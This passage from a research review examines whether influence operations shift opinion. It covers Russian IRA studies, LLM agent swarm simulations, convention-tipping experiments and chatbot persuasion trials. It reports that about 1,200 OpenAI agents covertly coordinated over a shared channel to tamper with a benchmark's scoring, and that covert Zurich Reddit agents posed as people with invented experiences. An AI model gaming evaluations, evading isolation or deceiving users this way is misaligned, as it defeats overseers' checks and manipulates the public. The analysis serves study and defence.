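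### Attitudes and votes in 2016

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people who received more of these posts changed more over the campaign. In simplified form, their model was

change in a person's answer = a + b × log(exposures + 1) + other characteristics

where b would be zero if exposure had no relationship with change. They also ran a version that only distinguished people with at least one exposure from people with none.

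Respondents gave their positions on eight policy issues, such as a border wall and tariffs on China, and their own ideology. They also placed Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton on the same nine scales, and the distance between the two placements measured perceived polarisation. The average relationship was 0.05 standard deviations for issue positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation. Almost none of the 18 individual results was statistically significant, and none was after a correction for the number of tests.

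To estimate the effect on votes, the researchers compared the predicted outcome under actual exposure with the predicted outcome under no exposure. Voting for Trump fell by 0.18 percentage points with exposure, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Two broader measures, one of which counted Clinton supporters who stayed at home or chose a third party, each gave a fall of about 0.4 points. Researchers and US investigators generally agree that the IRA was trying to help Trump, but none of these estimates is in that direction.

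The top of the interval, 0.78 points, could matter in a close election, but it applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and 0.78% of them switched from Clinton to Trump, about 0.16% of the electorate would have switched. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would change by about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin of about 0.2 points in Michigan but less than half his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, and Clinton would have needed several such states to win the election.

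### Interaction with the trolls in 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, looked for signs of closer contact with Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts than a tweet appearing in a timeline, where it may go unread. They had a confidential list from Twitter of 4,256 IRA accounts and surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. The surveys were conducted in October and November 2017 for a different project.

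Interaction included liking or retweeting an IRA tweet, following an IRA account, and having a friend whose tweet mentioned one. By this measure, 19% of respondents had interacted with the IRA at some point, and 11.3% had engaged directly. The people most likely to have done so before the first survey followed mainly political accounts from their own side, took a strong interest in politics and used Twitter often.

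The main comparison was between 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account between the two surveys and 1,106 who did not interact at all. There were six outcomes:

- how warmly respondents felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100
- how unhappy they would be to work or socialise with its members, or to have one marry into the family
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
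- how far they agreed with ten liberal or conservative statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

None of the six changed significantly. The paper plots the estimates rather than listing them, and all six 95% intervals include zero.

Because a month is a short time and one interaction is little exposure, the researchers ran a second test on data from February 2016 to April 2018. The only outcome available over that period was a five-point ideology scale. They compared people who had interacted with IRA accounts at least once (213 people), at least twice (110) or at least three times (67) with everyone else. They again found no significant effect, and the estimates leaned slightly towards less polarisation. Among people who interacted with IRA accounts, those interactions made up on average 0.1% of all their likes, mentions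 and retweets.

### What the null results exclude

A study may find no significant effect because any effect is small or because the study was too small to detect a larger one. To distinguish these cases, Eady and colleagues used equivalence tests, which check whether the data contradict the assumption that an effect is larger than some bound. For 17 of the 18 attitude outcomes, they could reject a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

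If people's changes on a 100-point question about the border wall had a standard deviation of 25 points, the test would rule out an average shift of more than five points, but not one of one or two points. Real campaigns rarely achieve even that much. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted issue advertisements moved positions by about 0.01 standard deviations, a twentieth of the test's upper bound. Their own data are strong evidence against mass conversion by Russian trolls, but are consistent with the trolls having had either no effect or as much effect as a professional advertising campaign.

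The 2017 study is less precise. For groups of 44 and 1,106, a plain comparison of averages has a margin of error, in standard deviations, of

1.96 × √(1/44 + 1/1,106) ≈ 0.30

The actual model adjusted for other characteristics and may have been somewhat more sensitive. Still, the main analysis could easily have missed a real effect of 0.15 or 0.2 standard deviations. Bail and colleagues tried several ways of enlarging the group of people who had interacted and got the same result.

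Neither study assigned exposure at random. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* criticises Bail and colleagues on this point, because people who already held strong views were more likely to come across IRA content. It contrasts their result with a working paper that found significant changes in the frequency and tone of tweets by users whom automated IRA accounts had contacted. The working paper's findings are also correlational, and a change in how someone tweets does not necessarily mean that their views have changed.

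The vote estimates have a related problem. Someone who already preferred Trump in April 2016 could not be counted as switching to him by November, and such people were the most heavily exposed. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the IRA's actual audience did not change its voting preferences, but much weaker evidence about how the same posts would have affected wavering Democrats. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between exposure and voting could have been different if exposure had been distributed differently.

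Earlier operations were also fairly rigid. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* found that accounts in the seven campaigns it studied mostly followed scripts and rarely adjusted to what their audience liked. The paper notes that language models now make real optimisation for an audience feasible, and that an operation using them this way would look measurably different from those seven.

### Awards from bots on Reddit

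A field experiment avoids the problem that people choose what they see. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users at random between April 2025 and January 2026. An award is a badge that appears under a post or comment, and each one cost the researchers about a dollar.

Some awards came from an account that looked like an ordinary person's and some from an account that introduced itself as a bot. Each award came with a short message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The two kinds of account and four messages made eight conditions, and a ninth group received nothing. The study had 2,442 observations, between 263 and 275 per condition.

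Awards did not make people post more in the next twelve hours. Recipients of a bot's lottery award made fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027), wrote less in total (p = 0.009), and wrote in a less positive tone. In the one encouraging result, people whom an apparent human had praised for their morals received more votes on their later contributions (p = 0.048). With nine conditions and many outcomes, a few results like these will turn up by chance. The researchers had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected values. They note that the increase in votes disappears under a stricter test and that the experiment may have been too small to detect weak effects.

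The clearest difference was that recipients were much more willing to reply privately to the apparent human than to the bot, especially when the message contained real praise rather than news of a lottery.

Oda and colleagues conclude that Reddit users may be resilient to simple manipulation, but not necessarily to schemes that simulate human conversation. Their experiment could not test such schemes, because each recipient got only one message of at most 100 characters, and neither account tried to argue for anything or build a relationship. The researchers excluded political forums and sensitive topics. They also didn't simulate a crowd, so recipients had no reason to revise their estimate of what other people think. The private replies suggest that a covert agent posing as a person would be more effective than a labelled bot, because more people would answer it.

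### The argument from scarce attention

After a decade of research, it is still an open question whether influence operations change public opinion (DiResta, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, 2026). Sceptics have a good three-part explanation for the null results.

The first is that an operation has to compete for limited attention with everything else in a person's feed. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed site that published considerably more with AI and remained as persuasive as before. But cheaper production doesn't remove the limit on attention, and more articles of the same quality will change little if hardly anyone opens them.

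Second, the people who do pay attention tend to agree already. Strong Republicans received most of the Russian posts in 2016, and the Twitter users who interacted with the IRA in 2017 had the most one-sided networks. Finally, political persuasion is difficult for everyone. Bail and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated the average effect of American campaigning at zero. Foreign operators should find persuasion even harder because they work under invented names and often in a second language.

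This argument is strong for persuasion and fits the data from 2016 and 2017, but it is weaker for operations that target norms. The average of 4 Russian posts among 145 comes from a national campaign on a large platform. In a county party's online group, forty agents could easily outnumber the humans. Reaching people who already agree is also less wasteful for an operation that targets norms, because it aims to make them voice or act on their views.

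### What the studies did not measure

Neither study of the IRA tested whether users came to overestimate support for a position. In Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, Renée DiResta attributes this effect to fake likes and shares. The closest question had respondents place Trump and Clinton, but not the public, on the issues. If an operation had changed only perceived norms, as the 2015 same-sex marriage ruling did, both studies would have found null results on every attitude question.

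Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) give the most developed reply to the sceptics in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, arguing that a campaign can succeed by changing what people talk about. They studied 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, which a Russian-aligned campaign called Storm-1516 planted between July 2023 and December 2024. The stories contained words that people rarely used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier", so the researchers could follow each story by counting posts and compare the weeks after its release with the four weeks before.

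In the first week, the share of posts about Zelenskyy on X that contained a story's keywords rose by 7.6 percentage points, from almost nothing. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 11 points. The keywords' share of Google searches about Zelenskyy rose by 5.3 points (interval about 1 to 10). Posts that accused Zelenskyy of any form of corruption rose from 10% to 17% of the total, so the new stories did not simply displace older accusations. A week later, the effect on corruption talk was gone and keyword mentions had dropped to about one point above their starting level. Over the whole 18 months, the 11 stories increased talk about corruption by about a tenth.

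These are large effects on conversation, and the searches suggest that real people were involved, though some were presumably checking whether the stories were true. They are not evidence about bots, because Storm-1516 mainly paid influencers with large followings, and an investigation by the French government agency Viginum found no widespread use of bot networks. Warren and colleagues also did not measure what people believed about Zelenskyy, or what they believed other people thought. The link to norms is an inference, which Linvill explains in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. If a subject dominates discussion, policymakers may conclude that the public cares about it and act accordingly, even if no voter has changed their mind. One member of Congress, Marjorie Taylor Greene, linked to the story about Zelenskyy's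 yachts while arguing against aid to Ukraine, though she may well have opposed the aid anyway.

Warren and colleagues also identify a weakness in any comparison between exposed and unexposed individuals. Suppose a planted story reaches one person on Twitter, who repeats it in her own words to a coworker who never sees the original. A study would put the coworker in the unexposed group. If the story affected both of them equally, the comparison would show no effect. Eady and colleagues captured retweets but not paraphrases or conversations at work.

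The outcomes also exclude harassment. An operation that drives a few election officials or local reporters out of public life could change what others dare to say, but a survey of 1,496 ordinary Twitter users would probably not include any of those officials or reporters.

Publicity about an operation can have effects of its own. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA may have had its largest effect "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". Speculation that Russia had decided the 2016 election fed doubts about its legitimacy, and those doubts may have made Americans more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. If so, the campaign changed a political norm mostly through publicity rather than through its posts. This is conjecture, however, and many domestic politicians were encouraging the same doubts.

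Slow change is the hardest to study. The main surveys in the 2017 study were a month apart and those in the 2016 study about six months apart, but a norm such as conceding defeat may erode over several elections. Longer experiments are possible with open methods and willing participants. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, for example, Chmel, Kim and Marshall (2025) encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow particular political creators for five months. Bail and colleagues point out that it would be highly unethical to run the equivalent experiment with a troll farm, which would mean sending covert propaganda to randomly chosen citizens.

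## How groups of AI agents coordinate

The accounts in earlier operations mostly followed scripts written by people. AI agents can do some of the work of coordinating accounts, and researchers have built populations of agents to study how. In most of these experiments, every participant is a language model, including the simulated public. The results are therefore good evidence of how agents interact but much weaker evidence of how people would respond.

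### The parts of an agent population

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a social network resembling X, in which some agents ran a political campaign and the rest played ordinary users. Each agent had a persona, a memory and an action policy. The persona was a written description of who the agent was and which side it was on. The memory stored what the agent had done and how others had responded. The action policy used both, along with the posts in the agent's feed, to choose the next move, such as writing a post, commenting, re-sharing or following someone.

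The environment also provided shared information and feedback. At each step, a recommender showed each agent up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random strangers. The re-shares and comments that an agent's posts had received were added to its memory before the next step.

Suppose an agent posing as a retired nurse writes that her neighbours no longer trust the vote count, and five accounts re-share the post. An earlier post about turnout got no response. Both results are now in the text that the agent's model reads before acting, so the agent will probably return to the vote count, even though the model itself has not changed.

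### Central direction, shared memory and observation

Under central direction, a person or program decides what each account does. A planner might assign ten accounts to post about one county's vote count, each from a different angle. The operator keeps control and the agents don't need information about one another, but every correction has to go through the planner.

Agents with shared memory read from and write to a common record, so whatever one agent learns is available to the others without an order from anyone. Coordination went much further in a real incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on, according to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). The agents were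 meant to run in isolation. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that they developed conventions for using a shared channel within hours of finding it. The incident shows that large groups of agents can organise themselves outside a toy experiment, although it was not an influence operation.

Agents can also coordinate without a private channel by observing one another's public posts. Each agent sees some of the others' posts and supports or imitates them. The drawback for an operator is that imitation may lead the group to behave in ways nobody chose.

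An operation can mix these arrangements. Schroeder and colleagues describe agents that adapt locally and occasionally synchronise with a central node, so investigators have fewer commands to trace.

### Ten campaigners among forty users

Orlando and colleagues tested how much coordination depends on what agents know about their own side. Ten of their 50 agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these agents leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. The researchers ran three 50-step simulations under each of three conditions.

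In the first condition, the campaign agents had only their common goal. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates' names. In the third, they had the list and met in a private channel every five steps to review how their posts had performed and make three recommendations each. A separate agent, the orchestrator, combined these recommendations into five ranked strategies for the whole group.

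| Measure | Common goal | List of teammates | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of their comments that went to one another | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per campaign post by ordinary agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the ordinary audience | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

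When campaign agents picked accounts to re-share, they chose teammates 82% of the time, even without a list of teammates. Random choice would have led them to teammates 18% of the time (9 of 49 accounts). They presumably chose teammates so often because posts that praised the candidate were easy to recognise and fitted their instructions. Most of the mutual support therefore came from the common goal alone.

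Most of the remaining coordination came from giving agents a list of their teammates' names. An agent with the list can treat any teammate's post as a cue, and the agents' stated reasons fit this. One re-shared a post because it had "already gained engagement from several teammates", and another repeated a message that had done well earlier. Orlando and colleagues call this a lightweight form of social learning, in which agents imitate whatever has worked for their peers.

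Deliberation could add little to this. The agents agreed on strategies such as boosting successful posts, keeping messages consistent and promoting one another, but agents with the list were already doing many of these things. A share of 0.96 also left hardly any room for improvement.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the result. The paper's main text states that no agents received explicit coordination guidelines, but its appendix describes the prompt with the teammate list as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the second condition combined teammates' names with an instruction to coordinate, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

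Deliberation had a larger effect outside the group. Re-shares by ordinary agents rose by 0.27 per post with the list and by 0.44 with deliberation, so the list alone accounted for about three fifths of the gain. The cascades of re-shares and comments that followed campaign posts also grew slightly, from an average of 3.84 posts with a common goal to 4.26 with the list and 4.56 with deliberation.

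Better coordination produced more re-shares, but from a similarly concentrated audience. The diversity score, which measures how evenly an agent's interactions are spread across ordinary users, did not differ significantly between conditions. Agents on the campaign's side also took up the hashtag much sooner, with over 80% of them using it after ten exposures or fewer. The researchers point out that using a hashtag is not the same as agreeing with it.

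Each condition was run three times, so small differences between conditions mean little. The hashtag appeared in 42% of original posts with a common goal and 54% with deliberation, but the standard deviation in the common-goal condition was 19 percentage points. The very low p-values for some results, such as a rise in the similarity of campaign posts from 0.89 to 0.91, come from tests that compare every pair of posts, even though pairs from the same run are not independent.

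### Conventions without a leader

The campaign agents had a goal from the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) asked whether agents with no common goal would still come to behave alike. The researchers used the naming game, in which Centola and colleagues had found a tipping point of about 25% among people.

In the standard version of the game, software repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five encounters but no mention of a wider population. The researchers ran the game with three generations of Meta's Llama models and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every population settled on a single letter. All but Llama 2, the oldest, did so within 15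 rounds of 24 encounters each. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also settled on one letter.

Agents reach agreement without a leader by reacting to whether their last choice matched their partner's. In tests with Llama 3.1, an agent almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and almost always switched after a mismatch. Once a letter becomes slightly more common by chance, agents who choose it match more often and repeat it, which makes it more common still.

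A group of AI agents can favor one option even when a single agent tested alone does not, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. When only the letters Q and M were available, agents with empty memories chose each about half the time. Neutral agents should also settle on each letter equally often as a group, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations chose M in all 40 of their runs, and Llama 2 populations chose it in 36 of 40. Claude populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs, which could be chance.

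The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the way it handles mixed experience. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the two letters were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. This kind of asymmetry can't be seen until agents have memories, and repeated encounters then amplify it. Testing one agent is therefore a poor guide for an operator who wants to predict which slogan or tactic a whole group will settle on.

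The researchers next tried to overturn established conventions with committed agents that always played the other letter. The number they needed depended on the model and on which letter the population already used.

| Model | Agents in population | Needed to overturn Q, the weaker letter | Needed to overturn M, the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
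| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations gave up M only when two thirds of the agents opposed it. Only Claude came close to the human figure for both letters. Each threshold is based on ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

### Larger populations and failures to agree

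Later work has repeated the basic finding and shown how much the thresholds vary. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents in a population of 24 overturned a convention after 162 encounters, or about 13 per agent.

Calling a language model for every move is impractical in very large groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) instead queried each model once for every possible memory and stored the probability of each answer. With two words and five remembered encounters, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories. Simulated agents then drew their moves from this table, and the researchers checked that the simulations closely reproduced games with live models.

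Larger groups were more predictable. When groups of GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", the smallest groups settled on "African" in 63% of runs and the largest did so in every run. Group size could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Large Llama groups, however, never settled on either "old" or "young".

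In those simulations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues placed the same kind of agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000, where each could meet only its neighbours. One network had a few highly connected hubs and many agents with few links. In a population of 10,000 on this network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they occupied the least connected positions. Placing committed agents at the hubs was at least as effective as the other placements in every condition.

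For most models, agents on a network were easier to tip away from an established convention than agents who could all meet, but Llama agents were harder to tip when the established convention was the stronger one. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on sparse networks. These networks also allowed Llama agents to agree on "old" or "young", because stable neighbourhoods could reach local agreements that then spread. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), smaller networks of 16 agents with three neighbours each sometimes fragmented instead of agreeing.

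The options agents choose between matter as much as the network. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues had agents coordinate on the names of emotions. A committed 3% could move a population based on a DeepSeek model from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible however large the committed group was. Going through a third word first sometimes reduced the total number of committed agents needed to reach a difficult word, but fewer than one in ten of the possible detours had this effect.

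All these words were equally good answers in a game, whereas political positions are not interchangeable. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, therefore used 100 pairs of opposing positions, many of them political, and nine models. They told one agent at a time what all the others currently supported and asked for its own choice. The agents had no memory and received neither arguments nor rewards. For almost all models and topics, the probability of choosing the first position followed

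P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

where m is the share of the group holding the first position minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own leaning. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

With β = 2 and a mild leaning towards the first position (h = 0.1), an agent in an evenly split group chooses that position 60% of the time, and the group drifts towards it. If three quarters of the group hold the second position, an agent chooses the first only 17% of the time. A group that starts out almost unanimous for the second position will therefore stay there, even though every member leans towards the first.

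A temporary push can have a lasting effect on a group's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3. The fixed agents supported classifying people by biological sex, while the others leaned towards gender self-identification. The group changed sides and did not change back after the fixed agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 fixed agents moved the group only while they were present. An operator would need to know the model and the topic to count on a lasting shift.

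### What simulated publics can show

Agents may behave like the people in Centola's experiment because they are reproducing published research on conventions, including that experiment, instead of forming a convention themselves. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this objection to the naming-game results in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They gave 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up was familiar. Most models identified it as a coordination game and stated that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer could predict how the game would end.

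In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argued that the models interpreted the game as involving a single partner. If agents had permanently stuck to their first successful letter, the population would have stayed divided among many letters. And if the agents were reproducing an outcome they already knew, a small committed group should not be able to overturn a convention.

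The reply shows convincingly that the course of the game depends on whom the agents meet, but it doesn't establish that people would behave the same way. This matters less if the question is whether agents coordinate, since agents that do so because they have read about coordination would still do it in an operator's service. But if researchers use agents as stand-ins for the public, what the agents have read becomes a serious problem, because the simulation may reproduce an old finding that researchers mistake for new evidence.

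Shared training can also look like coordination. In the 2026 benchmark, agents running on the same model matched in all of their first twenty encounters, always by choosing the first name in a list of ten. This happened with five models. The agents agreed from the first encounter, so they can't have negotiated the choice, and matched because copies of one model had the same habit. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list for every agent, which rules out this shortcut. But when the researchers offered the whole alphabet, the agents all tended to choose A.

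The same doubt applies to the campaign simulation, where campaign agents wrote very similar posts even without a list of teammates. Their posts scored 0.89 for similarity, compared with 0.62 for those of ordinary agents. Some of that similarity probably came from giving one model the same instructions ten times.

The simulated audience is a bigger weakness. All 50 agents ran on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so a re-share by an "ordinary user" is the model's prediction of what such a person would do. The campaign also controlled a fifth of all accounts, and its audience had few rival sources of news. In 2016, by contrast, Russian posts were rare in most American Twitter users' timelines. The simulation therefore starts with a level of exposure that real operations have struggled to achieve.

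*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models "emerging but still unreliable", citing inconsistent and biased agents. The thresholds in particular should not be applied to newer models, because they already range from no committed agents to the entire population, depending on the model, the words and the network.

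### Five claimed capabilities

In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI agents relax the limits that human labour set on earlier operations, and that a swarm of them could fabricate a consensus that seems to span rival political camps. They call the resulting harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. Human attention would still be limited, but their argument relies on agents using it better by joining communities and adapting to them. They name five advances that would make this possible, and the evidence for these is uneven.

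- Coordination in real time. Experiments and the incident at OpenAI have demonstrated that agents can divide work and align their behaviour without detailed orders. One operator running thousands of personas in a political campaign is a forecast, and the article says only that this "could" happen. The article also warns that swarms might abandon the limits their designers set, which fits the finding that groups can settle on choices their members would not make alone.

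- Mapping and entering communities. Software can already map social networks and track topics. Whether agents can then win a real community's trust and change its norms is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents might work from the edge of a network, where political mobilisation often begins. In the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, the edge was the least effective place from which to overturn a convention. Starting a protest and replacing a settled norm are different processes, so both could be right.

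- Imitating people. This is demonstrated for individual texts, since the article cites research in which readers rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. It remains a forecast for whole groups of accounts, whose posting times and wording would also have to look independent. The campaign agents in Orlando's simulation did worse on this as coordination increased, because their posts became more alike and they re-shared more of the same material.

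- Self-optimisation. Agents that review their results can adjust their tactics, as the deliberating agents did every five steps, and this went along with a modest rise in re-shares from simulated users. The article's picture of millions of small tests, with the winning versions spreading at machine speed, is a forecast. It also assumes that enough real people respond to provide a usable signal.

- Permanent presence. Software can obviously post around the clock. The claim that agents could live in a community for years and slowly change its language and identity is a forecast, and a simulation of 50 steps can't test it.

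## What AI agents do to opinions and group conventions in experiments

Most experiments on how AI agents affect people pair one person with one chatbot that argues for a political position. A few place people in a group with several agents, which is closer to the situation a swarm would create.

### One person and one chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest set of experiments. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again.

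A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's average agreement by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size were 3.5 points apart. Giving a model information about the person it was addressing added only 0.4 points, so an operator would gain little by tailoring arguments to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

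*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points on average, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

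The advantage seems to come from volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as debaters who had trained against the AI. A covert agent posing as an ordinary forum member has to write roughly as people do to avoid detection, so it would lose most of its advantage in any single exchange, though it could still hold thousands of exchanges at once.

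Among participants recontacted five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The models also raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence in the pound, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

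Chatbots also outperform campaign advertisements when people have to pay attention to both. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations raised the share in favour of lower state college tuition fees for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. (These figures count people who moved into support, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.) Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Instructions to rely on facts had worked best in the *Science* experiments of 2025, but here they made no difference overall and cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. A technique that works with one model may therefore fail with another.

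### Attention and reach

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Most research on AI persuasion relies on such enforced exposure, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

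A chatbot's covert arguments over eight weeks moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The covert chatbot could also argue only when its subject came up, which may not have been often. That limit is realistic, though, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a political argument.

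An operator who wants to change a whole population has to consider both reach and the effect on each person:

average change in the population = share reached × average change among those reached

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how many people would choose to talk. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to it, or 0.88%. If each of those conversations had the 21-point effect of the open conversation, the average change among everyone who saw the advertisement would be

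0.0088 × 21 ≈ 0.19 points

A covert chatbot that moved each user by only one point would have the same total effect if it reached 19% of the population. The weaker method could therefore have a larger total effect if many people already used the chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that showing their advertisement to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes if the lasting effect were 5 points instead of 21.

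*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a gap between strong results in studies and the lack of any visible effect in real politics. Limited reach may explain this gap, but the calculation applies to persuasion by argument. Readers can see at a glance that most comments under a post agree, which takes far less attention than a conversation of several minutes. Experiments with a single chatbot cannot show how much seeing this agreement influences readers.

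### Covert agents on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The users had not agreed to take part in the experiment. Other AI models guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts so that the agents could tailor some replies.

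*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that became public afterwards. In 43% of them, the agent claimed an identity or personal experience it could not have had. According to public reports, the accounts earned between 6 and 12 deltas each.

The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, and users objected to the deception and the profiling. Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The results therefore never went through normal publication.

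The experiment shows that covert agents can win arguments, at least by the forum's own measure, among people who ask others to challenge them. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so an agent almost always spoke without support from other agents, and the experiment did not test the effect of a false majority. A delta records what one person said on one day, and nobody has measured whether those changes of mind lasted.

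### A description game with people and agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied the effects of varying the share of AI agents in a group. Their experiment resembles the naming game, but people and agents built a convention together, with no established one to overturn.

Each group had 24 members. In each of 40 rounds, software paired them at random and showed both partners the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. The figure stayed the same in every round. Each member wrote one English sentence describing it, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. If one wrote about a sitting rabbit and the other about a triangle above a square, the score would be low, and either might borrow from the other's description in the next round. Higher scores earned more money.

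The researchers recruited 127 people through Chinese universities, 79 of them for the main comparison. Participants knew that a partner could be an AI, but not how many agents there were, if any. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that can interpret images. Their only instruction was to earn as many points as possible, so they had no position to promote and no orders to work together.

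Players could write whatever they liked, so they could agree partially. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between all members' final descriptions, where 1 would mean that everyone wrote the same thing.

| Share of agents | Humans | Agents | Strength of consensus | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
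| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

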